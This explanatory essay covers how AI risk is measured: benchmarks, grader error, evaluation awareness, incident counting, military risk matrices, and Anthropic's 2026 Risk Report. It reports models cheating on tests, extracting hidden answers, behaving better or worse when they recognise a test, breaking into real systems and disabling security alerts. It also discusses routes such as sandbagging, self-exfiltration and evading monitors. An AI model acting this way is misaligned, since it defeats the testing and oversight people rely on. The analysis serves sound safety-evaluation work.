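Weighted simulation works for cars because engineers can film ordinary streets and count how often pedestrians step out. An army has no similar data on how often its next enemy will disguise a missile launcher as a bus. An enemy who discovers that the disguise works will use it more often, which can make a rare failure common. Real images of enemy equipment are often scarce, so it is hard to check whether a simulated launcher looks realistic.

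Cummings (2026) argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* that real-world testing was essential for finding hidden faults in self-driving cars, and that testing AI weapons only in simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights. She wants governments to build physical test ranges and agree on standard tests. A range would help find faults, but it could not provide anywhere near 271 million miles of ordinary use. If a targeting system made no mistakes in 300 varied trials, the upper bound on its error rate would still be about 1%, or 10 wrong targets in a list of 1,000.

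Financial crises are rarer still. A trading model may have data from thousands of days, but the days within one crash are not independent. If a model had gone through ten separate crises without a serious failure, the upper bound on its chance of failing in the next would be 26%, assuming the next one resembled the others. A bank could simulate 10,000 more, but this would only measure more precisely how the model performs in simulated crises, which may differ from real ones.

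Extrapolation has a similar weakness, because it assumes that whatever causes moderately bad days also causes the worst ones. In a crash, lenders may demand their money back and force funds to sell, which pushes prices down and forces other funds to sell. A trend fitted to calmer days would contain little evidence of how far prices could fall this way.

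## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

A chatbot can pass 300,000 safety tests and still do harm once people use it. The tests may measure the wrong thing, the grader may make mistakes, or the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Few studies have compared test results with real use, partly because AI companies hold most of the data. In one comparison by OpenAI, a standard set of difficult prompts was about as accurate as a coin toss at predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common.

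### What a refusal benchmark measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. AIR 2024, for example, is a benchmark that covers risks named in government regulations and company policies, such as self-harm and hate speech. Testers give a language model prompts that ask for harmful help in each category and record how often it refuses. A high refusal rate does not necessarily show that the model is safe.

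For self-harm, the damage is that somebody gets hurt after talking to a chatbot. The benchmark's prompts are requests that its designers thought a person might make, but someone in a crisis might instead ask about the maximum dose of a painkiller in the middle of an ordinary conversation. The scoring rule also counts a refusal as a success even if it is curt and the person needed the number of a crisis line, or if they find the same information with a search engine a minute later.

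Refusal rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest a correction:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, refused 97.8% of the self-harm prompts and 95.1% of the hate speech prompts. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, about 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 0.14% concerned hate speech. For self-harm, the formula gives 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or one request in about 90,000. For hate speech it gives about one in 15,000. Two refusal rates less than three percentage points apart therefore become a sixfold difference in exposure. (The researchers also give figures for violence and sexual content, but these do not fit the formula, apparently because two entries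 changed places. On either reading, one of the two categories comes to about 1% of all requests, at least 800 times the figure for self-harm.)

This is still only a rough guide. It assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as the benchmark's prompts, and it treats a novelist's question about a suicidal character as exposure to harm. It also leaves out severity, though six hateful jokes are probably less bad than one answer that contributes to a suicide.

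### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

Most safety benchmarks have similar gaps. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and recorded which kinds of risk each one covers, how it measures probability and severity, and how it connects its score to harm outside the test.

| What the benchmark does | Number out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Tests only for risks that its designers defined in advance | 170 |
| Searches for new ways to trigger a known type of risk | 33 |
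| Tests a well-documented weakness of machine learning that safety tests usually ignore, such as errors on unfamiliar data | 5 |
| Looks for risks that nobody has foreseen | 2 |
| Uses a pass/fail rate as its main or only measure | 166 |
| Distinguishes between levels of severity | 36 |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 |
| States which risks or problems it does not cover | 72 |

The reviewers concluded that none of the benchmarks measured probability or severity well enough to support a decision about risk. An engineer estimating how often a valve will fail allows for its operating temperature, the chance that two valves fail together and the uncertainty in the data. A typical benchmark gives a failure rate, such as 2% of prompts, with no margin of error.

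That 2% failure rate can also cover failures of very different severity. If one model writes 20 insults in response to 1,000 prompts and another writes 20 usable recipes for nerve agents, a pass/fail benchmark gives them the same score.

The review gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight, and sorting risks into "foreseen" and "unforeseen" takes judgement, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact numbers. A pass/fail test with fixed prompts can work well for a narrow purpose, such as checking that an update has not broken an existing safeguard. It is a problem when a company presents the result as a measure of the model's overall safety.

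Benchmarks of language models' abilities have weaknesses too. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles about benchmarks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Suppose one model scores 94% on 300 questions and another scores 92% on a different 300 of the same difficulty. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about a third of the time.

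Small gaps like this are common because many benchmarks have become too easy. Ulurmak and Kurban also cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that the best models' scores had bunched together on 29 of them. This had happened on 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which recommends ways to design, run and report such tests, answers some of these criticisms. Anthropic defines a safety test as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. The definition covers both deliberate requests for something harmful and innocent but risky questions, such as what the right dose of a drug is. A tester who applied it to the painkiller question would penalise a wrong dose, and might also penalise a refusal that left the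 person to guess.

This definition deals with two of the problems by not equating refusal with safety and by including severity. It leaves out how often people ask each question, because it concerns the model's response to a particular input. It also requires someone to decide what the right response would have been for each of thousands of answers.

### How graders and settings change a score

People cannot read that many answers, so testers often have a second language model grade them. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are really harmful. If p is the true share of harmful answers, d is the share of these that the grader catches and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then:

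measured rate = pd + (1 − p)f

The table applies this to three invented graders that read exactly the same answers.

| Grader | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Measured rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Strict | 98% | 4% | 5.9% |
| Lenient | 60% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

A company could report that harmful answers had fallen by more than three-quarters if it switched from the strict grader to the lenient one, even without changing the model.

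Testers can correct for this if they know how often the grader is wrong. They have people label a sample of the answers, estimate d and f from it, and solve for p:

p = (measured rate − f) / (d − f)

For the strict grader, this gives (0.0588 − 0.04) / (0.98 − 0.04) = 0.02, which is the true rate. But a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. If the testers had put f at 3% instead of 4%, they would have estimated the rate of harmful answers at about 3%, and if they had put it at 5%, about 1%.

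Graders need to be more accurate when the misbehaviour is rarer. Williams and colleagues, whose simulation replays real ChatGPT conversations with a new model, predicted that 1.7 answers in 100,000 would involve calculator hacking. A grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would add 10 false cases per 100,000, about six times the predicted number. The researchers had validated their graders, but they used the same ones before and after release, so a consistent error would affect both the predicted and the measured rates. Close agreement between the two would therefore show that the simulation predicts what the grader will flag, but not that the grader is right.

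People who check an automated grader can make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes a grader that marked some work by Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. Peralice at first assumed that the grader had bugs, because the model's description of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look at the code showed that the grader was right, because the solutions did not use the numbers the model had claimed.

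The software around the model, or harness, can matter even more than the grader. It presents the task, passes on the model's actions and controls how much of the model's earlier work stays visible to it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that tests ability rather than safety, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark organisers' harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed long histories so that the model could continue working.

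OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but a poor harness is a serious problem in a test for dangerous abilities. Testers might conclude that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack when it only lacked access to its own notes.

When a model cheats on a test, its score depends on how the testers detect and count the cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol handled software tasks, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR found that its result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and passes another 20 by cheating. It scores 80% if nobody notices the cheating, 60% if the testers count it as failure, and 75% if they discard those tasks.

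### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues looked for it in three ways, all using GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

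| Source of the transcripts | Separate copy says "test" | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

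The first column measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it notices one unprompted. The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its false alarms came from students who wanted help with assignments and users who were trying the model out.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped one of its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Mythos may have recognised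 more of the audits as tests, since this measure leaves out cases in which recognition had no visible effect. cheema rightly complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much.

According to *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* (Brinsa, 2026), OpenAI reported in December 2026 that its models, too, recognise or suspect tests more often with each new generation. Testers may therefore have to replace a scenario that last year's model did not recognise as a test.

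### How far recognition changes behaviour

Some models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as a speaker explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. This is good evidence that recognition had been improving the model's behaviour, although suppressing the patterns might also have affected the model in other ways.

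peralice used a simpler method. Claude Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, each worked on a task that offered a tempting but forbidden shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
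| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The experiment used one scenario and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But the drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and it raises doubts about the model's good results elsewhere. On peralice's full set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with an exploitable flaw, so some of its apparent honesty may be skill at spotting traps.

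OpenAI found the opposite effect in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). The researchers studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. They compared each model's success rate in tests with its success rate in similar decisions during real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

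The researchers then varied what they told the models about the task. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference. Stating the test's real purpose raised the success rate substantially, and stating a false purpose lowered it. According to Brinsa, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test checked whether it respected warnings, but only 18% of the time when told that the test checked its resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. A model checking for hidden instructions would presumably treat a genuine warning as a trick and ignore it.

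This gap of 74 percentage points is between results with a helpful hint and results with a misleading one. An ordinary test gives no hint, so its error should be smaller. But the experiment shows that a safety score can depend on the model's guess about the examiner's intentions, which has nothing to do with how safely the model works.

Google DeepMind found something similar with its Gemini models, according to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*. Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial, and it did more unethical things when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise.

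These results are compatible if a model's behaviour depends on what the test appears to be for. The line that peralice added mentions agent behaviour, which hints that somebody is looking for misconduct, while OpenAI's plain statement contained no such hint. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Either way, testers cannot correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because it can raise some scores and lower others.

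Models can also mistake real life for a test. In the incidents where Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, they explained away evidence that their targets were real. Training a model to behave well only when it detects a test would make such mistakes more dangerous.

### What outside reviewers can check

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The report argues that the company's models are unlikely to have severe hidden problems, using evidence from earlier models and from how Anthropic trained the current ones, as well as behavioural tests.

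METR reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusions changed during its review.

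The October review therefore gives only weak support for relying on the tests themselves. Someone who reads only a company's report can spot a gap in the argument, but cannot rerun a test or search the transcripts for signs of awareness that the company missed.

The same month, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR later drew on extensive private data to review a different danger, AI speeding up AI research (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Deeper access lets reviewers question how a company interprets its data as well as how it writes up its conclusions.

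### Comparing forecasts with what happened

The most direct way to find out whether a test predicts behaviour is to write down the prediction, release the model and count how often the behaviour occurs. Williams and colleagues came close to this with GPT-5.4. They fixed their predictions before looking at the rates of misbehaviour in real use, although the predictions reflected a change they made to their method after the model's release. For three earlier GPT-5 models, they worked out their simulation's predictions only in hindsight. They also compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some forbidden content, such as sexual material, rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release.

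The challenging prompts predicted the right direction in seven of the 13 cases, and the simulation did so in 12. Coin tosses would get seven or more right half of the time, but 12 or more only about once in 600 attempts. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own company's method, but the challenging prompts still did poorly. One likely reason is that OpenAI chose them because older models had failed on them, and a new model may handle those prompts well but fail on others.

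The challenging prompts are still useful for testing how a model handles rare and difficult requests, but they seem to be a bad guide to how often it will misbehave with ordinary users.

Outsiders can rarely repeat this kind of comparison, because companies usually cannot share users' private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried their method on the public WildChat dataset instead. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.8 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time.

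### What monitoring after release adds

Monitoring can catch problems that no test designer thought of. Brinsa reports that one of OpenAI's agents turned off security alerts during internal use. A user had told the agent not to send Slack messages, and it applied that instruction to the alerts as well. A benchmark of dangerous requests would be unlikely to include such an instruction.

Developers can turn such failures into new tests. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built tests from the failures. It found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. But the company changed the model's training and monitoring at the same time, so the tests may account for only part of the improvement.

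*How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour. The combination makes sense because each method has different weaknesses. Monitoring, for example, can show how often a known problem occurs among real users, but only after they have encountered it.

A single measurement soon after release is not enough to establish how often a model misbehaves in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation may have caused some of this variation.

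Their data also covered only part of the model's use. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, users who had not agreed to share data, and companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. If a recruiter's software used GPT-5.4 to rank job applicants and ranked older people unfairly, that would not have appeared in these figures.

A company can miss a serious incident even when it keeps all the records. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search for break-ins that had happened during its cyber tests, but the agent overlooked a group of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across these transcripts in August while preparing files for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then ran a much wider search. It scanned for signs of internet access,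 such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious as the first four.

### What incident databases miss

Incident databases collect cases from many companies and countries, so they can reveal a type of failure that one company has never seen or has kept quiet about. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. Working out how often it happens is much harder:

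reported incidents = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

An incident database counts only reported incidents. Reported AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, which could mean that AI systems became more dangerous, that people used them more, or that journalists took more interest. If use doubled every year and the share of failures reported stayed the same, failures per use fell by a quarter each year. New laws that require companies to report serious incidents will probably increase the number of reports even if AI systems become no more dangerous.

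Waymo's crash figures are more informative because the company also publishes its cars' mileage. No public source gives the equivalent for chatbots, hiring tools or targeting software.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one database contains 200 incidents from a given year, another contains 150, and 50 appear in both. The second database contains a quarter of the incidents in the first. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, the true total is 150 / 0.25 = 600, and half of them are in neither database.

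The method assumes that appearing in one list does not make an incident more likely to appear in the other. Databases that draw on the same newspapers break this assumption, because both will include the famous cases and miss the obscure ones. The large overlap makes the estimated total too low. Some harms also have almost no chance of appearing in either list. An applicant whom a hiring tool unfairly ranks last may never learn that the employer used one. An army that strikes the wrong building in enemy territory may never find out who was inside.

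## Comparing different harms and deciding what is safe enough

Even with a perfectly accurate test, whoever decides whether a system is safe enough to use has to judge how severe each failure would be and set a threshold, the level of risk above which they will not accept the system. One failure in 10,000 uses would be excellent for an app that recommends restaurants but terrible for the controls of a lift.

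Some fields have set a threshold for a single kind of harm, such as the number of exceptions that puts a bank's model in the Basel red zone, or the four-fifths rule for hiring tools. But neither would help an official who wants to know whether a trading agent or a targeting aid is riskier, and can afford to test only one.

### The military risk matrix

Engineers often compare such risks with a risk matrix, a grid that combines severity and probability into one rating. The US armed forces use the one in *MIL-STD-882E*, the Pentagon's standard for finding and reducing hazards in its equipment, including software.

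The standard has four severity classes. A harm is catastrophic if it could include a death, a permanent total disability, significant and irreversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A permanent partial disability or a loss of $1 million to $10 million is critical. Losses between $100,000 and $1 million are marginal, and smaller ones are negligible. One death is therefore in the same class as a $10 million loss or a thousand deaths.

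The engineer then picks a probability level and reads off the rating. The standard's main text defines these levels in words, and an appendix gives the figures below as examples.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
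| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A risk's rating determines how senior the person who accepts it must be, but no rating automatically bans a system. Under Pentagon rules, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, a more senior executive must accept a serious one, and only the armed service's head of acquisition can accept a high one.

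Edition E dates from May 2012. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the current version. DeLuca and Vega report in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that this amendment carried out the first steps of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm, and that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a new edition.

The $10 million limit was already in the 2012 text, and prices have risen by roughly 40% since then. A $12 million loss today is worth less than $9 million in 2012 dollars, so the same damage in 2012 would have been rated critical instead of catastrophic.

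### Two cases with the same rating

Suppose a trading agent has a 1 in 50 chance each year of losing $12 million. Suppose also that a targeting aid nominates 1,000 targets a day, and each nomination has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a wrong strike that kills somebody. Both harms are catastrophic, but the probability level depends on whether the engineer counts single uses, days or years.

| System | Counted per | Probability | Level | Rating |
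|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent | Trading day | About 1 in 12,500 | Remote | Serious |
| Targeting aid | Nomination | 1 in 10,000 | Remote | Serious |
| Trading agent | Year | 2% | Probable | High |
| Targeting aid | Year | Almost 100% | Frequent | High |

The two systems get the same rating with either the short unit or the long one. But the trading agent loses an average of $240,000 a year ($12 million divided by 50), while the targeting aid causes about 36 wrong strikes a year (365,000 nominations divided by 10,000).

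Measuring risk over a small unit, such as a single nomination, can make a heavily used system look much safer than it is. If engineers cut the chance of a wrong strike to just under one in a million per nomination, the probability level would become "improbable" and the risk rating would become "medium", which a programme manager could accept. The aid would still cause a wrong strike about every three years.

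The verbal and numerical definitions can also conflict. The trading agent has an 18% chance of the $12 million loss over ten years, which the figures class as "frequent". But the verbal definition of "frequent" is likely to happen often during an item's life, so the loss better fits "remote", defined as unlikely but possible. The risk is rated high using the figures and serious using the verbal definitions.

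The ratings also don't account for whether the harm can be repaired or who suffers it. The trading agent's owners chose the risk, keep the profits in good years and may be able to raise new money after a loss. The people living near a wrongly chosen target did not agree to the risk, and any deaths cannot be reversed.

The matrix covers unfair treatment only when it costs money. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10,000 older applicants. Nobody dies or is injured, so an engineer could classify the harm only by its cost. If the employer settled a lawsuit for $9 million, the harm would be critical, but an $11 million settlement would put it in the same class as a death.

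The research group MIT FutureTech has used a five-level scale for AI risks that does include rights, privacy and democracy. The top level covers more than a million deaths, the complete abolition of rights, and economic losses of at least $100 billion. This equates a million deaths with a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, while the military standard equates one death with $10 million. A scale that covers more kinds of harm needs more of these equivalences, and each is a moral judgement that is easy to overlook in a table.

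### Putting a price on harm

Expected cost avoids these broad classes by converting every harm into money. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 for a safety measure that prevents one death among them, the value is $13 million. The US Department of Transportation has used roughly this figure in recent years.

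If each wrong strike kills two people, the targeting aid's expected cost is 36.5 × 2 × $13 million, or about $950 million a year. That is almost 4,000 times the trading agent's $240,000, so the official would know to test the targeting aid first.

If the harm depends on an attacker, the calculation also needs to include the chance that someone acts on the system's answer. In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) criticize current safety tests of language models for mostly grading harmful requests by severity alone. They weight the severity of each successful attack on a model's safeguards by the chance that someone would carry out the threat, which they estimate from the resources that would take. They found that models tended to guard most strongly against the threats that people were least likely to carry out.

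A serious objection to expected cost is that a total does not show how harm is distributed. *Quantifying Harm* compares a policy that harms 1,000 people chosen effectively at random with one that harms 1,000 people from a single group, such as poor African Americans. The totals are equal, but most people would judge the two policies very differently.

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, made a similar point about individuals. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes his example of 365 people each disabled for one day and one person disabled for a whole year. Both cases add up to 365 days of disability, but anyone who cares about how much a single person bears will think the second is worse.

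The worst harms may also be too large for anyone to pay for, as *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* points out. If a company with $10 billion in assets does $100 billion of damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the company too little reason to prevent the damage, even if a court could calculate the losses exactly.

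### Limits, human performance and rights

A government can avoid converting deaths into dollars by setting a separate limit for each harm. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. He also proposed a design target at least a thousand times lower.

Such a limit can protect a small group that faces a large risk, but somebody has to decide who belongs to the group. If the targeting aid kills 73 people a year in a city of 500,000, each resident has about a 1 in 6,800 chance of being killed that year, which exceeds Starr's limit. Averaged over a country of 90 million, the risk is about 1 in 1.2 million, well below the limit.

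Setting a separate limit for each harm can also lead to strange choices. Suppose a hospital allows at most ten deaths a year from errors by the software that decides which patients to treat first, and requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8 between groups of patients. If one program causes nine deaths a year and has a ratio of 0.82, and another causes two deaths and has a ratio of 0.78, the hospital would have to choose the first.

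Testers can compare a system with the people it would replace without setting a limit on deaths or putting a price on them. This comparison works fairly well for Waymo's cars, which drive on the same streets as human drivers. But Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a threshold for military AI, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. For example, ten copies of a model may all misjudge the same kind of building on the same day, while ten officers will probably make different mistakes. That is a good reason to require better than average human performance, but not to reject a system that reliably kills fewer people than the officers or drivers it replaces.

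Finally, a society can decide that no benefit justifies violating certain rights. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians even when an attack would bring a military advantage. A rule like this prevents a commander from justifying a terrible wrong to a few people by adding up small benefits to many.

Rights are harder to apply to accidents. Every system and every person has some chance of striking the wrong building or unfairly rejecting an applicant, so a ban on any chance of violating a right would rule out human officers and recruiters too. To avoid this, somebody again has to set a threshold, in this case for the tolerable probability of an accidental violation.

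### Anthropic's argument that its models are safe enough

A developer may write a safety case when a system's dangers can't be quantified. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a top claim, such as "this signalling system is safe enough for this railway line". Supporting claims explain why the top claim is true, and evidence such as test results backs each supporting claim. A reviewer can look for the weakest part of the argument.

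Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has much the same structure. It covers the dangers of misaligned models, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. The section on misalignment has the most formal argument. It concerns Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

The top claim is that these models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic considers eight ways a model might cause a catastrophe by misusing its access to an organisation's systems. For example, it might secretly hold back effort on safety research, hide weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, copy itself to outside computers, or undermine decisions in a major government.

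The argument then divides misalignment into three kinds: known problems, unknown problems that would appear in many situations, and unknown problems that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The three results add up to the risk from the eight routes, though Anthropic doesn't give numbers for most of the terms and argues for them in words. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how eight supporting claims fit into this formula, and thezvi comments on each claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The last column of the table includes both limits that Anthropic acknowledges and critics' objections.

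| Supporting claim | Main support | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight | In tests, they are bad at planning or acting without leaving signs | A model that was good at this might conceal it in tests |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Known cases look like misguided attempts to finish a task | Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect |
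| 3. Severe unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned models, and behavioural tests | Models may recognise the tests |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown misalignment in particular situations is low | Similar but weaker evidence, and the difficulty of carrying out a catastrophic plan | Testers may never create the situation that triggers it |
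| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the problems in claims 2 and 4 | A model would probably need several attempts, and monitoring would catch one | One unmonitored attempt might be enough |
| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the problems in claim 3 | Little direct evidence; the argument relies mostly on such problems being unlikely | If nobody has noticed the problem, nobody may be ready to stop it |
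| 7. The eight routes cover the danger well enough | Staff searched for other routes | The next serious incident may take a route nobody listed |
| 8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | It is hard to do undetected, and few people have a motive | Someone might plant a flaw for a minor purpose and cause far more harm than they intended |

Much of the argument relies on claim 1, because Anthropic often treats a lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that a problem does not exist. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the tests would catch a real problem. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model has a severe hidden flaw. If the tests would reveal it 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If the model is good at hiding the flaw and the tests would reveal it only 30% of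 the time, the chance is still about 7%. Anthropic acknowledges that if claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail too.

Claim 5 depends similarly on how many attempts a model makes. If monitors catch one attempt in five, they have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts, but only a 20% chance of catching a single attempt. A model with information about which activity the monitors skip could evade detection even more often.

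Anthropic itself lists three limits besides evaluation awareness. Models may be better at hiding than the company believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, and misalignment that appears only in particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Anthropic also became less confident in part of claim 3 after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions during the British AI Security Institute's test.

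Stating these limits makes the argument easier to check, but its conclusion is still a verbal rating. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) also rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. By August the rating had risen to "low", which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) links to recent cybersecurity incidents.

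As thezvi notes, these grades have no strict definition. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people. A yearly chance of one in 1,000 means 1,000 expected deaths a year, while one in a million means one. Someone could reasonably call either chance low, so a reader cannot tell from the rating whether the risk meets a limit like Starr's.

Ratings can also be wrong because of ordinary mistakes. Anthropic has filters that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but they did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk very low in February 2026, while the filters were still off, and raised it to low in August.

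### Who should set the threshold?

Anthropic also writes the thresholds for its own models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lists levels of ability that would call for stronger protections. One threshold is reached when AI doubles the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI helped. METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed it. The August report also reworded this threshold and the one for new biological and chemical weapons. Even if both changes were improvements, the same company revised the thresholds and judged whether its models had reached them.

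Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, object to this arrangement. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and leave public institutions to decide which to accept. No public body has set accepted thresholds for AI, so companies and AI safety organisations have set their own. Khlaaf and Myers West say these groups justify weaker thresholds by pointing to an arms race with China and to speculative threats to human existence.

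Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red teaming" from established engineering but dropped much of the rigour, which they call "safety revisionism". In engineering, a safety case is an argument that a particular system meets an accepted limit in a particular use. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer may choose the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West are mostly concerned with military AI, which they think should have to meet the same standards as other defence systems.

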